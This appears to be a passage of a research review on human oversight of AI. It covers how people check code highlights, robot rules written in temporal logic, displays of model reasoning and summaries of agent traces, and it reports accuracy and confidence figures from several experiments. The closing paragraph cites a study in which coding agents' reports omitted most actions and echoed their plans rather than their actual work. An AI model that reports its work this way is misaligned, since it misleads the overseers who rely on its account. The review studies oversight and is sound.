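| Average time (limit 10 min) | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Tests that the code passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |

Programmers were significantly faster with the highlights based on other people's changes than with those based on probability. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. One participant said he ignored the low-probability highlights because there were so many. The highlights based on changes had the advantage that people had already corrected these exact pieces of code, which isn't the case for ordinary software.

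The paper reports that programmers with the better highlights left 87% of unhighlighted pieces unchanged, while programmers with no highlights left 79% of all pieces unchanged. This difference is not good evidence that programmers with highlights neglected the unhighlighted code, because the 79% figure includes the pieces most in need of correction. A rough calculation from the paper's other figures suggests that, for the pieces the better highlights did not mark, the figure without highlights was also about 87%.

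One task contained an error that the highlights missed. Deleting a highlighted zero made the code pass the tests but left it wrong in one unusual case. Of the programmers with the better highlights, 3 of 9 submitted code with this error, as did 2 of the 11 without highlights. These numbers are too small to show whether the highlights made people less careful.

### When to show the flags

Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers read the code themselves before they see an automated review. In the invented example, a reviewer who finds 60% of errors on her own would keep those findings and add any flagged errors she had missed. The flags could no longer lower her total if she searched as carefully as before. But if she hurried because she expected the software to catch what she missed, she might find only 50% in the first pass.

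| Errors that the flags cover | Flags from the start | Flags after a careful pass | Flags after a hurried pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51% | 67% | 59% |
| 60% | 73% | 81% | 77% |

Tufano's team didn't test this order. Alberdi's experiment suggests that telling reviewers to look first is not enough, since the readers had that instruction and still did worse with the marks. An approval screen could instead hide its flags until the reviewer has saved her own list of problems. It could also keep that list in view afterwards, in case she is tempted to drop a real problem because the software didn't flag it. The review would take longer, because she would have to read the whole plan before the software could help.

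Another arrangement keeps the software's findings from the first reviewers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's results. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had selected it. This did better than conventional reading. The AI's flags can't influence the radiologists' own search, but unlike MASAI's method, this one doesn't save them time. An organisation might use it for plans that could do serious harm and let the software choose how many people review the rest.

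Software that flagged more errors, especially those people tend to miss, would help under any of these arrangements. Meanwhile, an approval screen could state what its software has checked, for example "dates and budgets checked; missing steps not checked". Reviewers would then have less reason to treat an unflagged plan as complete. None of these experiments tested such a notice, and reviewers who see it on every plan may soon stop reading it.

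## Robot mission rules shown as logic, English and decision trees

When people give a robot rules instead of a list of steps, each rule may look reasonable, but together the rules may allow the robot to do something it shouldn't. Highlighting can't mark a flaw like this because it isn't written on the page. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can find such flaws, and whether showing the rules as logic, English or a decision tree helps. The researchers work at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which does research for the US military.

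### One rule in three formats

Engineers often write a robot's rules in a formal language because software can then prove whether a program obeys them. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for stating when a measurable quantity, such as position, must meet a condition. The experiment relied on two of its operators:

- G[a,b](condition) means that the condition holds at every step from a to b.
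- F[a,b](condition) means that the condition holds at one or more steps from a to b.

In this invented example, a robot moves along a corridor of squares numbered 0 to 6. Its home is square 0, a flag is on square 4, and an enemy that never moves is on square 6. The robot starts at home and at each step moves one square or stays put. It picks up the flag automatically when it reaches it. The robot wins if it brings the flag home within ten steps without ever coming next to the enemy. With x for the robot's square and ∧ for "and", its rule as a formula is:

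```
G[0,10](x < 5) ∧ F[0,10](x = 4) ∧ F[0,10](x = 0)
```

As English:

```
All of these are true:
    At every step from 0 to 10, the robot is below square 5
    At some step from 0 to 10, the robot is on square 4
    At some step from 0 to 10, the robot is on square 0
```

As a decision tree:

```
Below square 5 at every step from 0 to 10?
   | yes                              | no --> Not allowed
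   v
On square 4 at some step from 0 to 10?
   | yes                              | no --> Not allowed
   v
On square 0 at some step from 0 to 10?
   | yes                              | no --> Not allowed
   v
Allowed
```

MIT News (2023) gives the reviewer's question as "If the robot follows these rules exactly, does it always win?" Here it does not, because the robot is on square 0 at step 0 and so meets the last condition before it moves. It can then walk to the flag, stay there until time runs out and still obey the whole rule.

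The rule allows 3,465 ten-step paths, and only 63 of them bring the flag home. A reader who pictures the robot fetching the flag and returning is picturing one of those 63. Changing the last condition to F[8,10](x = 0) would leave exactly those 63 paths, because the round trip takes at least eight steps.

Readers don't need to know the logic symbols to use the English version or the tree, but they still have to imagine the path that fails, such as a robot waiting beside the flag. Flowcharts have helped readers of branching procedures, and graphs have helped people check an AI model's reasoning, but those readers were checking steps that were on the page.

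### Sixty-two people and a game of capture the flag

The experiment used a similar grid game in which a blue robot had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding red robots, which never moved. Most of the 62 participants were members of the public, but some were specialists in formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Each person took a short course on the game, the notation and the three formats, with practice questions and feedback, and then judged 30 cases drawn at random from 60.

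For each case, people chose one of three answers: the rules guarantee a win, no plan can satisfy the rules, or the rules allow a loss. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They earned $5 for taking part and 67 cents per correct answer, and the most accurate earned another $25.

On average, people got 45% of the cases right. Half of the 60 cases were valid, meaning that the rules guaranteed a win, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. However, someone who correctly rejected a losing set of rules was still marked wrong if her reason was that no plan could satisfy it.

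Accuracy depended heavily on whether the rules were valid. People judged valid rules correctly more often than not, by 0.8 standard deviations, but usually misjudged rules that allowed a loss, by 1.1 standard deviations.

Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias and suggest two causes. People may be reluctant to do the extra work of processing a negative case, or they may stop looking once they find one winning plan. Either habit would produce the same scores, but the remedies differ. A reviewer who leans towards approval could be told to be stricter, while one who stops at the first winning plan needs to look for losing ones.

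Format had no detectable effect on accuracy, although people tended to prefer the English version. If the cases were split evenly, each format received about 620 judgments. By a rough calculation, the experiment would probably have detected a difference of eight percentage points, but it could have missed a smaller one. The English version was a line-by-line translation, and a well-written explanation of what the rules were for might have done better.

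People were only 0.09 standard deviations more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, so their confidence was almost useless for identifying wrong answers. The 13 people who rated themselves as familiar with formal methods were very confident either way. Greater familiarity was associated with higher scores, but the correlation was modest (0.28).

The participants had only just learned the game, and even the specialists seldom check rules by hand in their own work. The researchers don't use the 45% to predict how well people would check real robots. But real rules would usually be harder to check. Siu told MIT News that the rules in the experiment were no longer than a paragraph, much shorter than in any real system.

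### Specialists reading formal specifications

Earlier studies tested only people with some training, who scored higher. In most of these studies, participants had to say what a statement means or what follows from it, which is easier than judging whether it permits anything harmful.

Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot, in *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, tested 120 people who knew Z, a formal language for describing software. One of their four experiments concerned "if" statements. For instance, participants read a rule that an overheated reactor never reports "OK", and had to say what follows when the report is not "OK". Nothing follows, because something else could be wrong, but many people conclude that the reactor has overheated.

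Participants got 98% of the simplest inferences right and 73% of the hardest kind. They did better when the statements described realistic systems (90%) than when they described colours and shapes (79%), though in the other experiments participants often did better on the abstract versions. Expertise was the strongest predictor of a correct answer. The errors were systematic, and several people often made the same one. Vinter and colleagues point out that a team reviewing a document together could therefore miss an error that its members share.

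*Formal Specification Comprehension* (Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, 2014) reports a test of 25 students on a course in Z, a formal specification language. They correctly answered 89% of questions about symbols, 79% of those about "if" statements, and 66% of those in which one "if" statement contained another. They did worst (63%) on operations whose descriptions didn't cover every situation, the question type most similar to a plan with a missing case.

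In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied linear temporal logic, a relative of STL. They did so after hearing a roboticist make a mistake in a short introduction to the logic, which nobody in the audience corrected. Students got 23–24% of their answers wrong when translating formulas into English, compared with 15% for researchers who had used the logic before. Both groups made more errors when translating English into formulas, with students getting 47% wrong and researchers 28%.

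An English version of a rule may not settle what the rule means. In this logic, "red until green" guarantees that the green light will eventually come on, but half of the 57 students in one round and 9 of 11 in another missed this guarantee. Someone who reads "the light stays red until it turns green" could easily miss it too.

Wording can also help. Students misread an operator called "after", which means "in the next state". Greenman and colleagues renamed it "next_state", and their data suggest that this reduced the confusion. In an experiment by Czepa, Amiri and colleagues, 215 people wrote rules for business processes, and the rules were more often correct when built from a set of standard patterns than when written in temporal logic. Both results concern whether people can state or understand a rule, but a reviewer who understands every rule may still not think of the path that fails.

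Greenman's participants also judged whether a given sequence of events satisfied a formula. This is easier than finding a sequence that breaks the user's intention, and they did better on it than Siu's participants did on their own task, though they chose between two answers instead of three. Siu and colleagues reanalysed Greenman's data and found that people again had more trouble when the right answer was no.

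### Drawing the robot's path

If reviewers fail because they don't imagine enough behaviours, making them work through some might help. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same laboratory, tested this with 55 people. The new game was simpler, because the robot only had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming next to an enemy. Each person judged ten cases as valid or invalid.

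One group only had to answer. The other two first had to draw paths on the grid that obeyed the rules. They needed three winning paths to call the rules valid, or one losing path to call them invalid. For one of these two groups, software checked each path and rejected any that broke the rules.

| | No drawing | Drawing | Drawing with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 62% | 66% | 67% |
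| Average time | 20 min | 36 min | 40 min |

Drawing roughly doubled the time people took and had no detectable effect on accuracy. Only about 15 people per group remained after the researchers excluded those who gave up, so a gain of as much as 15 points is still possible. Even without drawing, scores were higher than in the first experiment, but guessing would have earned 50%, and the game was different. People's confidence again didn't reliably distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones.

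The paths people drew help to explain the failures. Without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the rules. When the rules were invalid, people who wrongly approved them were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed the rules than people who correctly rejected them. Those who approved had understood the rules well enough to follow them, but three winning paths can't show that every path wins. Some of those who rejected the rules did so because they had drawn a losing path that the rules didn't allow.

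Requiring people to draw three successes may even direct their attention away from failures. Hurley and colleagues suggest that it could focus people on only some of the possible paths. One participant used a more promising method, imagining a "suicidal" robot that was trying to get caught. An approval screen could encourage similar thinking with a prompt such as "Describe how the agent could follow this plan and still cause harm", but the experiment didn't test this.

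The follow-up also weakens the case for a general bias towards approval, because this time accuracy did not differ reliably between valid and invalid rules. The bias may depend on the game, the answer options or how the flaws are hidden, or the follow-up may have been too small to detect it.

Software could show reviewers what a rule allows, so they wouldn't have to imagine it. Siu and colleagues propose showing example runs next to the rules, and the follow-up recommends generating unusual cases automatically. Whether the examples reveal a flaw would depend heavily on how they are chosen. In the corridor game, a path picked at random from those the rule allows would lose 98% of the time and expose the flaw, but a demonstration in which the robot fetches the flag and comes home would make the same rule look sound. If only one path in a thousand failed, random examples would probably miss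 it too.

When people can define failure exactly, as in these games, software can search for a failing path without their help. Human reviewers are needed for intentions that are hard to write down, such as "complete the task safely", because software can't search for violations of a requirement that nobody has specified. A reviewer would have to look at the unusual runs and recognise what was wrong.

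Bad examples may also help people learn how a robot behaves. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) reports a user study in which people corrected wrong demonstrations of a robot's behaviour. The findings suggest that correcting the demonstrations and explaining their reasoning helped people remember the robot's policy over time. However, the study tested whether people could predict what the robot would do, not whether they could tell that its policy was unsafe.

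### Programmers checking AI-written assertions

A newer experiment found the approval pattern when programmers reviewed assertions written by AI models, a task many now face. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a program's result breaks a stated condition. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), 86 Python programmers judged ten assertions each. An assertion counted as incorrect if it would raise an error on even one correct result, so to find the flaw, programmers again had to think of a case where it fails.

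One function, for example, returned the numbers that two lists had in common, without duplicates. The incorrect assertion looked plausible and worked for most lists, but it raised a false error if the first list contained a shared number twice.

Programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect, with similar confidence in both judgements. The signal detection formulas give a d′ of about 0.62 and a c of about 0.33, so the programmers were poor at telling the two apart and tended to approve assertions.

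Some assertions came with a comment in plain English, but overall the comments did not improve accuracy. Inaccurate or incomplete comments led to worse judgments than exact ones, yet they raised average confidence to 4.25 out of 5, from 3.99 with no comment. An English version of a plan could therefore mislead reviewers if the model writing it omits a condition. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated the assertions, so current models would probably make fewer mistakes, but the experiment gives little reason to expect people to catch the rest.

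*claimcheck* (2026) describes a tool that uses AI models, rather than a human reviewer, to compare a formal specification with the user's request. One model translates the specification into English without seeing the request, so it can't fill gaps by guessing what the user meant. A second model then compares the translation with the request. This could catch a rule that is narrower than the request, but not an omission in the request itself.

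### Claims of interpretability without human tests

Siu and colleagues also checked whether other researchers had evidence for calling formal rules interpretable. They searched for papers on temporal logic published from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 that made this claim. Three cited relevant social science, but none of them used the findings in its method. None of the 25 tested whether people other than the authors could interpret the rules.

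The lack of human testing extends beyond temporal logic. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched for papers on explainable AI and found 18,254. Of these, 253 mentioned some kind of human evaluation in the title or abstract, and only 128, or 0.7% of the total, included a test of the method on people. The search would have missed papers that described such tests only in the main text, but even if the true number were ten times as high, 93% of the papers would have no human test.

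## Model reasoning shown as text, pseudo-code and graphs

Many AI models write out a series of steps, known as a chain of thought, before answering, and several research groups have tested ways of displaying these steps to people. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, asked 125 undergraduates at two US universities to check solutions to school mathematics problems. The errors in these solutions were mostly visible on the page, unlike the flaws in the robot rules, where format had made no detectable difference to the people checking them.

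### One wrong sum in four displays

The solutions had four to seven steps and came from a collection in which other researchers had planted and labelled errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, turned each solution into four displays. In one problem, the task is to find the area, in square feet, of a bathroom that is ten 6-inch tiles wide and 20 long. The right answer is 50. The solution below has an error in its fourth step that was made up for this example, and its layouts are simpler than the originals.

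As plain text:

> The width is 10 × 6 = 60 inches. In feet, that is 60 ÷ 12 = 5. The length is 20 × 6 = 120 inches. In feet, that is 120 ÷ 10 = 12. The area is 5 × 12 = 60 square feet.

As stepwise text, with a summary of the problem on the left and one step at a time on the right:

```
Width:  10 tiles × 6 in     |  Step 4: Convert the length to feet
Length: 20 tiles × 6 in     |  120 in ÷ 10 = 12 ft
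Goal:   area in square feet |  [Back]  [Next]
```

As pseudo-code:

```
width_inches  = 10 × 6
length_inches = 20 × 6
width_feet    = width_inches ÷ 12
length_feet   = length_inches ÷ 10
area          = width_feet × length_feet
```

As a graph:

```
Width 60 in   --÷12-->  Width 5 ft   --+

+--×-->  Area 60 sq ft
Length 120 in --÷10-->  Length 12 ft --+
```

In the pseudo-code and the graph, the two conversions are one above the other, so a reader can see that one divides by 12 and the other by 10. In the text, another calculation separates them, so the reader has to remember the first conversion or know that a foot has 12 inches. She could also ignore the steps, since each tile is half a foot long and the room must measure 5 feet by 10 feet.

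Each student used one display for ten solutions, judged whether each solution was correct and, if not, named the wrong step.

| | Plain text | Stepwise text | Pseudo-code | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Exact wrong step found | 66.1% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 85.2% |
| Average time per solution | 64.7 s | 59.5 s | 60.1 s | 57.9 s |

All three new displays were significantly better than plain text for judging solutions and for finding the wrong step. The three did not differ significantly in verdict scores, and no two displays differed significantly in time. The paper reports the same test statistic for its overall comparisons of verdicts, wrong steps and times, which is probably a copying error, so the comparisons between pairs are more reliable.

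### Nine wrong solutions out of ten

Of the 500 solutions in the pool, 450 were wrong, and each student saw nine wrong solutions and one correct one. A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, higher than the average score for any display.

The scores still show that students caught more errors with the graph than with plain text. The graph group must have caught at least 84% of the wrong solutions to average 85.6%, even if everyone in it recognised the one correct solution. The plain-text group can't have caught more than 82%, even if nobody recognised the correct one. But a display that only made students more suspicious would also have scored well, and with about 31 students per display, each judging one correct solution, the experiment can't show whether the graph made students reject correct solutions more often.

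The results for finding the wrong step are more convincing, because a student can't locate an error just by being suspicious. Someone guessing among four to seven steps would be right 14–25% of the time. The graph's advantage over plain text was also larger for finding the step (19 percentage points) than for verdicts (12 points). Students therefore seem to have followed the solutions better with the graph. Research on rare targets suggests that they would probably have found fewer errors if most of the solutions had been correct.

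Each of the nine wrong solutions had a different type of error, such as a wrong operation, an invented fact or a missing step. Format made no significant difference for any single type. The new displays usually scored higher, however, and Zhou and colleagues take these results as a sign that the benefits extend across error types. But there were only about 31 verdicts per display for each type, and by a rough calculation the experiment could easily have missed a gain of 20 points. It therefore can't show whether a graph helps people notice missing steps.

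*Critical or Compliant?* (2025), another experiment with planted errors, found a low detection rate for omissions. One explanation it offers is that readers fill in unstated steps themselves. In the bathroom problem, a reader who knows that the answer should be in square feet might convert the inches in her head and not notice that the solution omits this step.

### What the new displays had in common

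Other things changed besides the graph. All three new displays put the problem beside the solution, added a summary of its numbers, and gave each quantity the same colour wherever it appeared. They also had buttons for moving through the steps, and the stepwise text and the graph, unlike the pseudo-code, hid the other steps.

The stepwise text included these additions but kept the reasoning in words, and it produced an improvement of seven points, compared with 12 for the graph. The five-point difference between them is the experiment's closest test of the graph itself, and it could be due to chance. A designer could therefore start by making these additions while keeping the reasoning in sentences.

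The experiment doesn't show which addition helped. If a solution used 12 tiles instead of 20, the summary would put the right number next to the wrong one in the same colour, whatever the notation. Colour alone is a less likely explanation, because in an earlier experiment people accepted more wrong answers when highlights linked an answer to its question.

Each student used only one of the displays, so their ratings aren't direct comparisons. The graph was rated highest for understanding, finding errors and overall satisfaction. The pseudo-code was rated highest for engagement, and the stepwise text for whether students would choose it to study mathematics.

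### Argument graphs for verbal and visual puzzles

In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) kept the content more similar across formats. They had GPT-5.4 build an argument map, a diagram of the reasons for and against a conclusion, for each puzzle. They then turned each map into both a graph and a text with headings and bullet points. Each of the 204 participants saw one format and solved either verbal puzzles, such as working out the order of seven objects, or visual puzzles, which involved completing a pattern of shapes. Participants answered each puzzle, read the AI's reasoning and then gave a final answer. The reasoning supported a wrong answer in five of the 15 puzzles.

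| Graph compared with text | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong reasoning | 14 points less often | No significant difference |
| Overrode wrong reasoning and answered correctly | 13 points more often | 23 points less often |
| Rejected sound reasoning | No significant difference | 19 points more often |
| Satisfaction | Lower | Higher |

On verbal puzzles, the graph appears to have improved people's judgment rather than just making them stricter. By a rough calculation from the paper's figures, they rejected sound reasoning only about three percentage points more often. The graph helped only on the hard puzzles, where people followed wrong reasoning 20 percentage points less often. In an exploratory analysis, the benefit appeared mainly among people who said they enjoyed effortful thinking.

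The results for visual puzzles are consistent with cognitive fit theory. A graph of an argument can show that a conclusion rests on two premises, but the reader has to go back to the picture to check a claim about a pattern of shapes. Some participants asked for highlighting on the picture itself. Wang and colleagues caution that their result applies to argument maps and not to every diagram of visual reasoning.

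Like the doctors with the icon display, people preferred the format that worked less well for them. Those who used graphs for verbal puzzles found the graphs harder work and less satisfying, while those who used them for visual puzzles found them more engaging and helpful.

This experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the graph either. Its boxes contained shortened statements, and people had to hover over a box to read the full text. They could also open and close branches of the argument. The benefit on hard verbal puzzles might partly come from the shorter wording, which also accounted for much of the advantage of some formats in the research on programs.

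Smaller experiments have found little or no effect on accuracy. In *ReTrace* (2025), 18 people judged a model's answers. They were right 17 times out of 18 with its raw reasoning, 16 with a timeline and 17 with nested blocks. The questions were too easy to reveal much of a difference, and people were highly confident with all three formats. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) combined 12 attempts at each question into one graph showing how many included each step. Eighteen graduate students answered 82% of comprehension questions correctly both with the graph and with the separate attempts, but reported less effort with the graph. Lower effort might encourage people to check more often, though neither experiment tested that.

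*Interactive Reasoning* (2025) presents Hippo, a tool that turns a model's reasoning into a tree that users can edit before they see the final response. Users could remove a mistaken assumption this way, but only if they had noticed it.

### Red marks in a long chain of reasoning

The school problems took a few steps, but models now often produce reasoning with more than 100 steps. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a tool that draws long reasoning as a diagram and marks suspected errors in red. An AI model first splits the reasoning into sentences and identifies which earlier statements each one depends on. The software then checks facts against web search results and uses a logic program to test whether each conclusion follows from its premises.

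One view arranges the steps along a line, with red arcs from each suspected error to the later steps it affects. A second view groups the steps into sections and links each conclusion to its premises. A step that looks sound but relies on an earlier error gets a red outline.

One mathematics student used these links on a 97-step solution, so she didn't have to reread every step in order. She started at the final answer, which was outlined in red, and followed the red path back to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it. Flowcharts had made this kind of backward search easier in programming experiments.

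Most of the red marks, however, are false alarms. On 13 samples of reasoning with 1,171 checkable sentences, the software found 80% of the errors on average, but only 31% of the sentences it marked were wrong. At these rates, a reviewer would see about 26 marks on a chain with ten errors, and 18 of them would be mistaken. GPT-5, given a simple instruction, found fewer errors (66%), but more of its marks were correct (43%).

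The researchers chose to catch more errors and accept more false marks, since they judged that checking a marked step is quicker than searching the whole text. That is reasonable if reviewers check each mark, but they may start ignoring the marks, as one programmer did when a tool highlighted too much code. Many of the false marks share a source, because when the software wrongly marks an early step, it can also mark the later steps that depend on it. A reviewer who traces these marks back to the early step can dismiss them together.

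The evidence that ReasonDiag helps people is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Sixteen people tried it on two examples and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors, but no group did the same task with plain text. The study therefore measured users' satisfaction, not whether they found more errors than they would have with plain text. Some users struggled with the diagram when one step affected many others, and one said it became impossible to tell which steps were connected.

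### Why a sum is easier to check than a plan

The bathroom problem includes every fact needed to solve it, each step of the solution follows a fixed rule, and there is one right answer. A reader can find the error by checking the steps or by working out the area another way. The problems were also meant for much younger pupils, so the students knew the subject well.

The timeline in the shop's server plan allows 85 minutes between starting to copy the records and connecting the website. A reviewer can check the subtraction using the plan alone, but to judge whether 85 minutes is enough, she needs to know how many records there are and how fast the connection is. Even then she can only estimate. A graph could show that the website depends on the copy, but not that the copy might fail. A missing conversion in a sum usually gives the wrong answer or the wrong units, but the plan's missing check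 leaves no such sign.

Software has the same difficulty. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues point out that red error marks suit mathematics because a step is often either right or wrong, while other subjects may need marks that express doubt. They haven't tested their display on open-ended problems.

Without an independent answer to compare against, reviewers may rely on whether they like the conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?*, people's agreement with a model's answer was the strongest influence on their trust, even when the reasoning was flawed. The more they agreed, the fewer errors they detected. A manager who already wants to move to the new server may therefore read the steps less critically, whatever their format.

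Reviewers may also see only part of the model's reasoning. According to a survey in the ReasonDiag paper, the chat products of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed users only a summary of it as of March 2026. A reviewer who sees a gap in a summary can't tell whether the model skipped a step or the summary left it out.

Diagrams of reasoning may still help reviewers notice when later steps in a plan treat a guess as a fact, which is a common weakness. Another ReasonDiag user traced the reasoning behind an answer about baseball statistics and found that the model had first given a figure with the words "I'm not sure". Later steps repeated the figure without the doubt, although the model had found no new evidence. If a plan's diagram linked each step to the assumptions behind it, a reviewer could trace "connect the website at 23:30" back to a guess about copying speed and ask someone to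 test it. To measure the diagram's benefit, researchers would need to give other reviewers the same assumptions in a list and compare the results.

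## Finished agent runs shown as flowcharts, cited summaries and checklists

People reviewing an AI agent's finished work, unlike those reviewing a plan, have a record of what the agent did and found. This record, called a trace, can include the agent's steps, reasons and screenshots, and is often too long to read in full. In three studies at Microsoft Research, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues examined whether other ways of showing a trace help people find the agent's errors. Each study used the web agent Magentic-UI and had 12 participants, who worked for a large technology firm and knew something about agents.

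### Aquarium tickets in four formats

In the first study, people gave the agent tasks and decided for themselves whether the results were right. One task was to work out how much a family with children aged 5 and 2 would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets if they went four times a year. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed this, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and only two people noticed.

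Part of an ordinary trace for this task might look like this. The prices and wording are invented.

```
Step 1: Find ticket prices
   Opened the aquarium's ticket page. Adult ticket: $40.
   Scrolled down. Opened "Plan your visit". Went back.
   Under-3s free. Youth price not shown, so used $30.
Step 2: Find pass prices
   Opened the membership page. Family pass: $300.
Step 3: Calculate the saving
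   4 × (2 × $40 + $30) − $300 = $140
```

As a flowchart:

```
Find ticket prices --> Find pass prices --> Calculate saving --> $140
```

As a cited summary, in which the bold words open screenshots:

> Four visits would cost $440 at **day-ticket prices**. A **family pass** costs $300, so the family would save $140.

As requirements and assumptions:

```
Requirements
   ☐ Find the ticket price for each family member
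   ☑ Find the price of a family pass
   ☑ Compare the costs for four visits
Assumptions
   • A youth ticket costs $30
   • The family lives outside Washington State
```

The guess about the youth price is in the trace, but a reader could easily skim past it. The flowchart omits it, the summary puts it behind a link, and only the list makes it prominent. The list also includes the assumption about where the family lives, which isn't in the trace. Someone has to notice such an assumption before it can be listed, and in these studies the researchers did that by hand.

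### Three summaries compared

In the second study, the researchers summarised finished runs by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, each in one of the three shorter formats. Each participant saw three tasks per format, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer, and could also open the full trace. For each task, they judged the answer correct or incorrect, or said they had too little information to tell.

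| | Flowchart | Cited summary | Requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Right answers judged correctly | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time on wrong answers | 427 s | 294 s | 542 s |

The list of requirements and assumptions did best, but the result is uncertain. The percentages for wrong answers come from 9, 12 and 15 correct judgments out of 23. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the flowchart and the list in about one experiment in seven.

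Each format was also tested on different tasks. With the flowchart, people had to judge a link to the version of the dog genome current in May 2020. With the list, they had to judge which gyms were within five miles of a museum, and that may be easier to check. Scoring also differed, because "too little information" counted as a correct response to both wrong answers shown with the cited summary, but to only one of the two shown with each of the other formats.

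People using the list opened the full trace eight times, versus four for the flowchart and two for the cited summary. Reading the trace could explain some of the list's advantage and some of the extra time. No group had the trace alone, so we can't tell from this study whether any of the summaries improved on it. On average, people liked the ordinary trace least of the four displays, but the eight who were asked which would best help them check an answer ranked it first.

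### More confidence in missed errors

The third study was a better test. The researchers combined the list with the full trace and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. A green tick meant that the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark that it hadn't found the information, and a red cross that the evidence contradicted the requirement. The agent used GPT-5, a 2025 model. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong, and the researchers balanced the tasks and their order across the two displays. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web.

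| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (out of 7) | 5.1 | 4.7 |

The paper doesn't give the counts of rejected answers, but its averages imply them. People caught no more errors with the new interface, and the whole gain in accuracy came from two fewer false alarms.

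The study had so few participants that its estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of 0.52 standard deviations to a gain of 0.94, and the time saved could be due to chance. Reviewers' confidence when they missed an error rose by 0.85 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88. That estimate comes from 11 missed errors per display, and the calculation treats each as if it came from a different person.

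If the rise is real, it removes a useful warning. With the ordinary trace, people were less sure when they accepted wrong answers than when they accepted right ones, but with the new interface they were about equally sure in both cases.

### Why a reasonable process can mislead

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues offer two explanations for overreliance. The first is that people accept an answer because the agent's process looks reasonable. In the second study, several people who accepted wrong answers wrote that the steps seemed logical. But an agent can visit the right pages in the right order and still misread a price. A flowchart emphasises the order of the steps and hides what happened within them, which would explain why flowcharts did worst.

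Looking at the process also helped people. One participant rejected a list of family hikes because the agent had no step for checking whether the reviewers who recommended the hikes had children. A reader who knows what the task requires can spot such an omission in a flowchart.

A newer experiment with a more detailed diagram supports this. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people to review finished runs in which either the instructions or the agent's work contained an error. In some sessions, participants saw the agent's chat, its progress checklist and the output. In others, they also had Trace2Flow, which turns the agent's recorded actions into a graph. Users could open each step, see its inputs and outputs, and rerun it.

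| Error in the run | Found without graph | Found with graph |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of articles sent to each other's destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| No step for saving non-fiction books to their own sheet | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Old customer reviews not filtered out | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| A fictional place accepted as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| All sessions | 30% | 65% |

The graph helped most when the error changed the shape of the process. The missing step for non-fiction books appeared as two branches where there should have been three. The graph made little difference for the fictional place, which was an error inside a step. Many of the errors in the Magentic-UI study were also inside a step, in what the agent found or concluded, so the two results are compatible.

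Every run in this experiment contained an error, so suspicion alone could have raised the scores. However, many people who found the two errors that changed the graph's structure said the graph had helped them, which suggests that it did more than make them suspicious. The graph was most useful in combination with other evidence. People who also examined the output and compared sources, such as the instructions and the result, were right in 11 of 13 sessions. People were wrong in both sessions where they checked only the graph.

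### Ticks that repeat the agent's mistakes

The second explanation is that reviewers may have taken the ticks as independent confirmation of the agent's claims. The researchers filled in the list of requirements from the agent's account, even if it was false. Suppose the agent had recorded "Youth price: $30" without mentioning that this was a guess. The list would then have a tick beside the ticket prices and would not record the youth price as an assumption.

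This could explain why confidence rose in the third study. Fewer people there justified a wrong verdict by calling the process reasonable, which makes the first explanation less likely. But the new interface also had highlights, links and a short summary, and no group saw it without the ticks. Participants also tended to check what was easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere. Any of these could have made them more confident.

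In a real product, software would have to fill in the checklist, and the agent's own account would be a poor basis for doing so. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents. The agents' final reports mentioned only about one action in eleven. These omissions aren't necessarily misleading, since few readers want to know every file an agent opened. More worryingly, the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work. A checklist based on such a report could tick off a step that the agent planned but never carried out.

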